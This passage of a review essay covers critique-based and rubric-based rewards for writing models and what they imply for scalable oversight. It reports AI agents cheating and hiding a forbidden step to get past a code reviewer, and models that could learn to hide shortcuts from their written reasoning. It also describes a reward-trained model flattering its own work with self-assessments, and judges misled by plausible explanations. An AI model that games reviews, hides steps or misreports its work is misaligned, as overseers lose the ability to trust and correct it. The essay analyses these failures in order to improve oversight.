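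The critic was less accurate than the team's scalar reward model on all four benchmarks they used. On cultural and creative writing, for example, it chose the preferred text 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model. Yet training with the critic improved the base model's writing more, raising its score on the team's own test from 1.23 to 3.84, while training with the scalar model raised it to 2.83. The model trained with the scalar reward had begun to produce gibberish. It also appended long explanations of how well it had met the request, which made up 22% of its output, compared with 4% for the model trained with the critic.

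Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs shows how well a judge ranks ordinary texts, but training pushes a writing model toward unusual texts that the judge overrates. The critic may have done better because it overrated fewer of these texts, which has little to do with how well it judges voice. The team also used a different training algorithm with each judge, and trained the scalar model on about 200,000 preferences and the critic on about 10,000. The result may therefore be due as much to comparing two texts at a time as to the written criticism.

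The advantage was much smaller when training for both versions started from a model that had already learned to write from examples. People compared the critic-trained version, Writing-R1, with its scalar-trained counterpart on 166 requests. Writing-R1 won 28, tied 120 and lost 18. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage. Its critic model discusses qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement before choosing between two continuations of a story. The critic learned partly from the choices of professional screenwriters, who had given no reasons, so another model supplied the reasoning. On 300 prompts, people preferred the writing model trained with this critic in 66.8% of comparisons and one trained with a scalar reward in 20.9%.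 When the team used the same training procedure for both writing models, the one trained with the critic still won 62.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues credit the critic's detailed feedback and explicit reasoning. But as in *Writing-Zero*, the writer received only +1 or −1, so the critic's words could help only by improving its verdicts. Those verdicts matched the screenwriters' on 68.3% of test pairs, compared with 54.1% for the scalar model. The scalar model was a weak baseline, barely better than guessing, and *LitBench* showed that such models can do much better on fiction. The two studies are decent evidence that a critic that writes out its reasons need not train a worse writer overall, but neither isolates the effect on voice.

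### Rubrics and checks

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) does show the writer the rubric. For each request, a language model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges them into five to eight, and describes what a text must do to earn each score. The rubric serves as the reward and also goes into the writer's prompt. The writer therefore doesn't have to guess what the judge will look for, as the medical models had to when they padded their answers.

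On WritingBench, which also scores texts against criteria, the four-billion-parameter model improved from 0.681 to 0.863. In literature and art, where a legibility bias should be most visible, it improved from 0.64 to 0.84, slightly more than average. Four human experts also rated the trained models higher, with the eight-billion-parameter version's score rising from 0.592 to 0.741, but they used the same criteria as the LLM judges. These results therefore show only that the texts improved in ways people can name.

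Some of the improvement probably came from having the rubric in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the team didn't train, scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 when it revised its answers using generated criteria. Rubric quality also mattered. A writer trained to imitate examples selected with rubrics that a model wrote in a single step scored 0.719, no better than the 0.725 from imitation without rubrics. The same kind of training scored 0.816 with rubrics from the longer procedure.

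*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated overall quality from explicit requirements. A scalar reward model, trained on 200,000 human choices, scored the writing. A checker passed a text only if it met every stated constraint, such as a word limit. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B with each reward. WritingBench and WriteEval measure writing. The WriteEval score is how often Claude 4 Opus prefers the model's text to the best answer from six strong models. The last two columns measure how well the model follows instructions.

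| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Checks only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Both LLM judges rated the writing worse after training on checks alone than before it. On WriteEval, the model's wins fell from about 35 to 11 out of 890. This resembles loss, the strongest of the three claims about legibility bias, although a word limit is a much cruder standard than an editor's critique. Training on the writing score alone had the opposite effect. The model followed instructions less well and its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, so a holistic reward can damage a quality that is very easy to name.

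RLMR combines the two signals by lowering the reward of any text that breaks a rule until it falls below the group's average. Suppose three texts score 9, 8 and 2, and the second breaks a rule. Subtracting 4 from its score leaves 9, 4 and 2, with an average of 5, so training reinforces only the first. Among texts that obey the rules, the ranking still depends entirely on the holistic score. A developer can therefore enforce requirements that are easy to state without giving texts extra credit for meeting them. People judged responses to 200 requests and preferred RLMR outright in 45.5% of comparisons with the writing-score model and 33.5% of comparisons with the average. Ties account for some of the rest, and the paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure.

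### Learning from novels and edits

A model can also learn from good writing without anyone judging its own. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025), a model reads a summary of a novel so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then writes a detailed plan, and a frozen copy of the original model writes the chapter. The reward depends on perplexity (PPL), which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

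improvement = 100 × [1 − PPL(real chapter | story and plan) / PPL(real chapter | story)]

A plan gets a higher reward if it helps the frozen copy of the model predict the chapter the novelist actually wrote. The reward depends on everything in that chapter, including the voice, though names and events may affect it more.

Gurung and Lapata trained models on 22 recent novels and asked people who work in creative writing to compare the generated chapters. These evaluators preferred the trained seven-billion-parameter version to the original model 76.5% of the time overall. The gains were largest for creativity (81.2%) and language (80.0%). The two versions were about equal on plot and character, where evaluators preferred the trained version 52.9% and 46.7% of the time.

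Legibility bias would produce roughly the opposite result, since plot is one of the easier things to criticise. Each comparison rests on at most 20 judgments, though, so 76.5% corresponds to about 13 wins and 4 losses. With a three-billion-parameter model, people preferred the untrained planner for creativity and language. In early tests, they almost always preferred the real chapters to chapters written by any model.

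A professional editor who can only write "flat" beside a paragraph may still know how to rewrite it, and comparing the two versions shows what she couldn't explain. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They trained reward models to prefer the edited version, to predict the quality scores before and after editing, or both.

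The team's best reward model agreed with 74% of the judgments in a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons, while general-purpose language models did little better than guessing. The team then had another model revise drafts by imitating the professionals' edits and used the reward model to choose among the revisions. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores differed by more than a point. The experiment tests the reward model only as a way to select revisions, because the team didn't train a writing model against it.

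The reward model learned from edited paragraphs, and its judgment may not extend to whole stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) included it in a test where a judge must pick the preferred story out of four. It picked correctly 24% of the time, while guessing would give 25%.

### Why machine prose sounds alike

Readers often complain that AI prose is flat and uniform. Training on critiques is a plausible cause but not a necessary one, as Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) show in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. They studied two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy of the model after each training stage. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in the second, it learns from ranked pairs of answers. One family has a further stage that rewards correct solutions to checkable tasks. No stage trains the model on critiques.

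Each version wrote very short stories for ten prompts. An untrained model from the other family was used to measure how surprising each story was, by averaging −log p over its words and word-pieces, where p is the probability the model gave each one. Training made OLMo-2's stories 7% to 9% less surprising and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less surprising.

Almost all of that change happened in the first stage, so the examples that models imitate are one likely cause. If thousands of example answers share a polite, tidy manner, the model will learn the manner along with the content. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite Karouzos and colleagues, who identify imitation training as a major point where variety disappears.

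Another cause may be the taste of the people who rank answers. Zhang et al., whom the paper also cites, attribute part of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. The new results are compatible with this. Stories written after training on ranked pairs were no more predictable to the outside model than those from the imitation stage, but they were considerably more familiar to OLMo-2's final version. Ranking may therefore have moved the model towards a house style without making its prose more predictable in general.

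Optimisation alone can also narrow a model's writing. Suppose a model uses three narrative voices equally often, and a judge gives them average rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. In the idealised training described earlier, which weights each story by exp(β × reward), a β of 20 would make the model use the first voice 87% of the time and the third less than 2%, even though the judge rated all three similarly. This would happen whether the reward came from critiques or from choices.

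Critiques could add to any of these causes, for example if critics keep recommending the same repairs. The experiment proposed at the start trains one copy of a model on comments and another on choices. It could test this if readers also compared how varied the two copies' stories are. None of the studies of writing models discussed here ran that experiment.

Predictability is also an imperfect measure of flatness. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get good, less predictable stories from a model by making its word choices more random. The stories became more surprising, but some stopped making sense. In one, a river is on a map, but then the story says it hasn't existed for centuries, and later that it must have been erased. In a blind comparison of eight pairs of stories produced in different ways, the two authors preferred the more predictable story in six, perhaps because more predictable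 stories hold together better.

### When a judge misunderstands "creative"

The same study tested whether training that makes a writer predictable also makes it prefer predictable writing. Each version judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. In the best estimates, training increased no judge's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point when the judge was asked which story was better. Increases of up to about five points can't be ruled out for the pairs that differed most.

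Training did make the judges worse at understanding one word. To test basic competence, the researchers paired each story with a copy that had its words shuffled. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, untrained | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after imitation | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after ranked pairs | 47% | 98% |
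| OLMo-2, final version | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, untrained | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitation | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after ranked pairs | 40% | 98% |

Every trained judge failed when the question was about creativity. Most tended to choose whichever text was in a particular position. Zephyr's imitation-stage judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual".

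This is a problem for rubrics because a developer who notices that a model's stories are dull might add "the story is creative" to the criteria, and a judge like Zephyr's would then reward nonsense. The judge would have done better if asked the vaguer question of which story is better. These models are small, and larger ones may well understand "creative", but a developer should run a test like this one before relying on a named quality as a reward.

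### Why model judges cannot settle it

Most scores for writing models come from other models. Suppose an evaluator gives hard-to-name qualities a weight of w relative to easily named ones. It measures ΔN + wΔU, where ΔN is the improvement in easily named qualities and ΔU is the improvement in hard-to-name ones. If w is close to zero, a change in the writer's voice, for better or worse, barely affects the score. If the critic that trained the writer has the same low w, training can ruin the voice while the benchmark score still rises.

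Some evaluators miss much more obvious faults. Jia and colleagues saw the scalar-trained model in *Writing-Zero* produce gibberish during training, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest of any model in the comparison. Their own evaluator, trained on human preferences, gave it a low score.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* gives an example of a subtler failure. A language model judged a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, against a machine-written version of the same scene. In both, the narrator has dinner in a restaurant where the staff look down on her family. Ernaux describes the food and the resentment. The machine's narrator says this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The judge preferred the machine's version and praised its emotional depth. A stated theme gives a critic something more definite to praise than a theme the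 reader is left to feel, as in Ernaux's passage.

In *StoryAlign*, the most accurate existing judge, GPT-4o, picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 64.4% of the time when fluency was the deciding quality and 51.7% when creativity was. Judges generally did worse when a person had written the preferred story and models had written the others. But Xia and colleagues had language models do most of the initial ranking, with people checking it, and used the models' scores to identify the deciding quality. Their benchmark may therefore understate how far judges differ from readers.

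*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its critic by measuring agreement with strong LLM judges. This test can be circular, because a critic can do well by sharing the judges' blind spots.

### What expert readers prefer

The best evidence from human readers comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three AI models now long out of date. In one condition, the models received the same instructions as the writers, along with examples. In the other, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Then 28 experts with creative writing degrees and 516 general readers with college degrees compared human and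 AI passages without knowing which was which.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios. Each odds ratio is the square of the head-to-head odds, so it overstates the preference.

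Experts found the AI passages written with prompting alone clearly worse than the work of trained writers, but they preferred the passages from a model fine-tuned on an author's books. So GPT-4o could learn to write in a distinctive voice by imitation, without criticism. This fits the view that imitation data strongly affect how uniform a model's prose is. It doesn't show which stage of the original training had made the prose flat, and copying an established author's voice is easier than inventing one.

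The study also suggests that experts respond to more than they could easily list. An AI detector's score strongly predicted which prompted passages they would reject, but the stylistic features the study measured, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only 16.4% of that relationship. The rest may involve qualities that are hard to put into words, or identifiable features that the study didn't measure.

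General readers, by contrast, slightly preferred the prompted models' writing to the experts'. They hardly agreed with one another about quality (κ = 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the experts agreed moderately well (κ = 0.41). Holistic judgments can protect a narrator's voice only if the people making them care about it. If a developer replaced written critiques with the choices of readers like these, the model would learn to write more of the prose that experts rejected.

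## What this means for supervising work that people cannot fully check

An editor can read two short passages in full before choosing between them. A large program or a plan for a year of research is harder to judge, because it may look excellent and still contain a flaw that would take weeks to find. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't reliably evaluate unaided. In one method, a model points out flaws to help a person judge the work. If the model can't put a flaw into words, the person may never learn of it.

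### Critiques as help for a human judge

The method depends on a criticism being easier to check than to find. A reviewer might need a day to find the line of a program that deletes the wrong file, but only a minute to confirm the mistake once someone points to it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI with summaries. Labellers received a long passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and wrote down every flaw they could find in the summary. Some also saw eight critiques by a model.

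Labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws and needed only slightly more time. Some summaries contained a flaw that the human writer had planted and tried to hide. Labellers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The critiques could also have led labellers to accept false complaints, but the people who planted the flaws judged 71% of the complaints valid when labellers had critiques and 73% when they did not.

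Critiques also lowered the labellers' average overall rating of model-written summaries, from 5.6 out of 7 to 4.9. Reading good criticism may therefore help people judge a piece of work as a whole, so written criticism and holistic judgment don't always compete. However, most of the additional flaws that labellers found with critiques were minor, and the largest increase was in omissions, which are among the easiest flaws to name.

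### Recognising a flaw without naming it

Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model that can tell that a summary is poor can explain what is wrong with it. They trained one model to write summaries, to judge whether a summary contains a flaw, and to write critiques. A difference between these abilities could then not come from one model knowing more than another. To compare them, the team used each ability to pick one of two summaries that the model had written for the same question:

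1. **Generation:** pick at random, which gives the model's average quality.
2. **Discrimination:** pick the summary that the model thinks less likely to contain a flaw.
3. **Critique:** have the model criticise both summaries, have a person check whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and pick the summary with the less serious flaw.

People then rated the chosen summaries. A perfect chooser would beat a random one 75% of the time, because both would pick the same summary half the time, and a tie counts as half a win. Suppose summaries chosen by discrimination won 62% of the time and those chosen by critique won 57%. The five-point difference would be the gap between discrimination and critique, and it would mean the model was responding to something in the summaries that its critiques didn't get across.

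This gap resembles the articulability gap, but it concerns what one model can explain about one answer rather than people's preferences and the best criteria anyone has found for them.

The models recognised poor summaries better than they could explain what was wrong with them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap was about the same as for small models. The gap was also positive for a logic puzzle in which a solution has to satisfy every clause of a formula. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and answering questions about a text, where using the models' critiques to choose answers gave better results than using their own verdicts.

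A negative gap is possible because a checker screens the critique. A model that isn't sure where an addition went wrong can name a digit, and the checker will discard the complaint if the digit is right. A positive gap can also be misleading, because, as Saunders and colleagues suggest, the model may recognise a particular labeller's writing style and know that this labeller's summaries tend to be poor. That would be a shortcut like those that inflated the articulability gap for stories. The study is good evidence that recognising a flaw and explaining it are separate abilities, but weaker evidence that the difference consists of tacit quality. The researchers list as a limitation that their approach doesn't reach problems that "a model cannot put into words".

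### Critics trained to find bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors who knew which bug to look for then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that would receive high ratings.

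CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around fifty minutes on each task. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks unrelated to code.

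It also invented bugs and complained about trifles. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more of both faults. McAleese and colleagues therefore generated many candidate critiques and chose among them by

score = reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised

where a larger m favours longer critiques. Whoever sets m decides how many false alarms to accept in exchange for finding more bugs. People could improve on this trade-off. When contractors started from the critic's draft and removed complaints they didn't believe, the resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic's own and contained fewer inventions.

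The training method favours flaws that people can name, because a contractor had to describe every inserted bug. The team also tried training on unaltered code, but raters agreed less about those critiques and the resulting critics were worse. Relying on bugs that people can describe does little harm when the flaw is a security hole. It is harder to cover a program whose whole design is confused, because there may be no single line that a contractor could insert and label. A critic trained this way could become excellent at finding security holes but learn very little about design.

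The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their gaps and error rates are weak evidence about current models. General-purpose models with suitable instructions now do at least part of the dedicated critic's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.8 reviews the code of every proposed experiment before it may run. A second check compares the code with the written description and rejects the experiment if the description omits something important.

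### Ten failures that researchers can measure

The experiments also came from Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported on automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for training methods to reduce a particular kind of misbehaviour. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten kinds, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and then tried again.

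The score came from three to five public tests of the same misbehaviour. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. With results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. A method that makes no improvement on one of the tests scores zero, so success on the others can't make up for that failure, as with rubric criteria that must all be met.

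Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, agents based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of its gap, compared with 72% for the released version.

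Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten kinds, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven. But the comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck.

The agents learned from test scores rather than written criticism, so their results don't test legibility bias. They show how much AI systems can achieve once people have said exactly what they want. When the agents optimised a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so a varied set of tests captured something about, for example, honesty that no single test did. This is encouraging for anyone who writes rubrics, because several imperfect descriptions of a tacit quality might together protect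 it.

It doesn't help with qualities that no test measures. The team rejected methods that harmed general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions, but Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have harmed other abilities that nobody measured, and that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three similar projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that the metric often failed to capture what the task was meant to achieve.

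### Choosing between research proposals

The same month brought a much less favourable result for a task without such tests. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 machine-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. The team estimates that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time.

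The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. The others did no better than guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points in either direction, so the ranking of the models means little.

Part of the models' error was a preference for a quality that is easy to name, so the result does not necessarily show that researchers have a tacit sense of good research that models lack. Each proposal responded to a question, and the rubric told judges not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. Baig and colleagues found that the models focused on this anyway. The models' justifications relied on the question in 42% of cases where both proposals answered the same one, compared with 5% where the questions differed. When the team hid the question,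 accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 points.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of those 18, far worse than guessing. This is the expected result if the judge replaced "is this worth doing?" with "does this answer the question?", which is much easier to check. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure, but this is a fairly clear example of a judge favouring a legible standard against explicit instructions.

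Examples of the researchers' choices might have conveyed what the rubric didn't, but they helped only some models. Models that saw examples often adopted crude rules, such as favouring the techniques that a particular researcher liked. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, but didn't consistently help the other models.

The human side of the comparison is also less reliable than it appears from the 77% figure. Before discussion, researchers agreed on 53% of choices between proposals for the same question, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among the strongly confident but only 49% overall. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, since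 the models had no such discussion.

The researchers could explain most of their disagreements. In 23% of cases they expected different things to work, in 21% they weighted importance, novelty or feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A large part of research judgment may therefore be knowledge and priorities that people could state if asked but seldom write into a rubric.

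Models do much better when experiments show who was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (interval 1.15 to 4.37).

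*TasteVal* and *TASTE* differ in both task and standard. A model in *TasteVal* learns from its failed experiments, whereas nobody carried out the proposals in *TASTE*, so a model that disagrees with the researchers might be right. Other evidence on research taste is also mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, find that the newest models design studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly don't pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, find almost the reverse: models match researchers' broad directions but fall far behind on concrete approaches. *IdeaTaste* scores proposals by their resemblance to what researchers published later, so a good idea that nobody pursued counts against the model.

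### Blind spots that critics share

Using several critics makes up for the weaknesses of one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five critics misses a certain flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as having learned from the same descriptions of flaws, all five miss it in one case out of ten.

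Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no AI is trying to deceive them. They consider a plan in which AI agents gather the evidence for a safety case, an argument that the next generation of agents is safe. Where work is hard to supervise, some errors will be systematic and nobody will notice them. In the forum version of the paper, they add that the agents share weights and training data, and that the people who check them also share biases. If the safety case treats the agents' findings as independent, its conclusion can be wrong even when each piece of evidence is correct.

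Legibility bias would be one source of such shared errors. If people can't describe a flaw, it will be missing from the rubrics, the critiques and the data that train new critics. The same argument applies to other causes of shared error, and the size of the effect is still conjecture. In the study by Chen and colleagues, though, the same model proposed the experiments and reviewed them. A later review of 1,601 runs found cheating in 2.4%, including some where an agent had hidden a forbidden step to get past the reviewer. That review also used Opus 4.8, so it could have missed whatever that model is bad at noticing.

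### Faults that disappear from written reasoning

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of the cheating, because when Opus 4.8 misbehaves, its written reasoning still tends to show it. The company warns that this may not hold for future models. Training itself could remove such evidence. If developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking just as many without mentioning them.

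Hidden shortcuts of this kind would look like legibility bias, since in both cases training improves what appears in words and neglects the rest, but the cause is different. Shortcuts are easy to describe, and the model would have been describing them already. The penalty would discourage it from describing them, so the shortcuts would continue but be hidden.

The remedies differ too. Giving critics a better vocabulary would reduce legibility bias, but it wouldn't fix a model that has learned to leave things out of its reasoning. Not penalizing the reasoning preserves it as evidence, but doesn't help critics describe a flaw like a lifeless narrator. The two problems could still occur together. If developers trained a model on critics' comments about its reasoning, the model might learn to write reasoning that contains nothing for critics to object to.

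### The case for stated criteria

The argument for relying on words is strongest where the stakes are highest, because serious misbehaviour tends to be easy to describe. A model that lied fluently would be more dangerous than one that gave excellent advice in a lifeless voice, and lying is simple to put into words. Chen and colleagues studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, each of which fits in one line, such as "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". A security hole or a planted flaw in a summary is just as easy to describe once someone has found it.

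People can also inspect a written standard before anyone trains a model on it, and object that it gives too much weight to disclaimers or leaves out length. When rubric training made medical answers worse, researchers could find much of the cause by reading the criteria, and adding a single criterion recovered part of the loss. Nobody can read the choices of a thousand raters in this way. A scalar reward model trained on those choices may have learned to favour confident answers, and its developers will find out only if they test for it.

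Holistic judgment is also less reliable when people can't check the work. An experienced editor has a feel for voice because she has read thousands of stories and seen how readers respond, but nobody has comparable experience with proofs too long to read or safety plans for systems that don't exist yet. A reviewer's overall impression of such work would rest mostly on how it looks, and reinforcement learning on the reviewer's approval would teach a model to look convincing. Even on easier tasks, crowdworkers overlooked errors in answers that sounded assertive, and CriticGPT found errors in answers that holistic raters had marked "flawless".

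But an explanation can also make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, each shown with or without a supporting explanation. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. Adding a plain explanation lowered those rates to 29.7% and 12.6%.

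The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, with no clear effect on their ability to tell right from wrong. Cai and colleagues separate the two with a standard calculation. If z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, then

ability to tell them apart = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

For the averages above, this gives 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, so the judges did not get worse at this. Their overall accuracy also fell by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. The effect was largest in open-weight models, and two of the six commercial models became more likely to reject wrong answers.

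Stated criteria are useful because people can check them against the work. A criticism such as "line 40 deletes the wrong file" is valuable because someone can look at line 40. A reason that nobody checks may only make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Safeguards and how far anyone has tested them

Developers can keep some holistic comparisons out of training and use them only as a check. Competent judges would compare outputs from before and after training, without a rubric and without knowing which is which. If the rubric score rises while the judges increasingly prefer the older outputs, the rubric is missing something. Researchers have tried this with model judges, and the check exposed the medical answers' loss of relevance and concision. No one has yet shown that the same check with human experts would catch a decline in a quality they can't describe.

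Such a check needs many comparisons. With n comparisons, the margin of error on a preference near 50% is about 98/√n percentage points, so 92 comparisons give a margin of ten points and 400 give five. If voice declines by one point per training run, detecting the decline after a single run would take nearly 10,000 comparisons. Comparative judgment is a practical way to organise them, but expert readers are expensive.

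The comparisons also stop being independent if developers use them to choose among models. Suppose a team trains twenty versions that are all just as good as the old model, and tests each on 400 comparisons with it. The best of them would win nearly 55% of the time by luck alone. A team that does this repeatedly is training on the comparisons indirectly. Chen and colleagues dealt with this problem by using one unseen test to choose among the leading methods and then reporting results from Petri, which they had not used for any selection. Petri is a tool that simulates situations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

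Measuring the gap for each task would show where critiques are likely to leave something out. Both kinds of measurement exist, and each gave very different results for different tasks, so a single figure for "how much can be said" would be of little use to a developer. Nobody has tested whether measuring the gap before choosing the training signal leads to a better model. The measurement becomes difficult on work that people can't check, because it needs a trustworthy verdict to compare the critique with. Researchers can plant flaws instead, as the OpenAI teams did, but planted flaws are ones that somebody could describe, so they will make critics look more complete than they are.

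Mixing signals has been tried in training more than any other measure here. The writing model that lost reward for breaking explicit rules but otherwise trained on a holistic score did better than models trained on either signal alone. Mixing is a sensible default when some requirements are definite and the rest is a matter of taste. However, the supporting experiments used fairly small models, and a mixture protects voice only if the holistic judge can recognize it. If both signals come from similar language models, they may both miss the flaws that the mixture was supposed to catch.

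Probing a judge model's internal states could recover information that its written criticism leaves out. Probes have done this in tests, mainly when a polished but inferior answer had misled the judge, but they had to be trained on human verdicts. A simpler method uses the judge's own estimate of whether an answer is flawed. In Saunders and colleagues' work on summaries, using this estimate to pick the best of several revisions written without critiques seemed to work at least as well as revising with critiques. Neither method gives people a reason they can check. A policy trained against a probe or an unexplained estimate might also learn to score better without improving its answers, so it seems safer to use these signals to decide which outputs a person should examine.

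Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The pseudonymous forum author frmsaul similarly argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026) for delegating tasks with an easily verified score, while people decide which scores are worth raising and why.

Evidence supports only parts of this division of labour. People improved on CriticGPT's critiques by deleting problems it had made up. They added less to the search for training methods, where thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Nobody compared human and automated choices of what to measure, the step where a quality that nobody has named would be most likely to be left out.

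People also need to understand what they are deciding about. The projects in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often came away with a wrong impression. A person who has to approve everything in such a log will end up relying on the summary, and therefore on whatever was easy for the model to put into words. It would be better to reserve a few decisions for people, such as which project to pursue or whether the evidence of safety is sufficient, and give them the time and raw material to judge. *TASTE* suggests a way to do this: let experts judge separately, discuss their disagreements and record how confident they are, and treat their agreement as informative mainly when that confidence is high.
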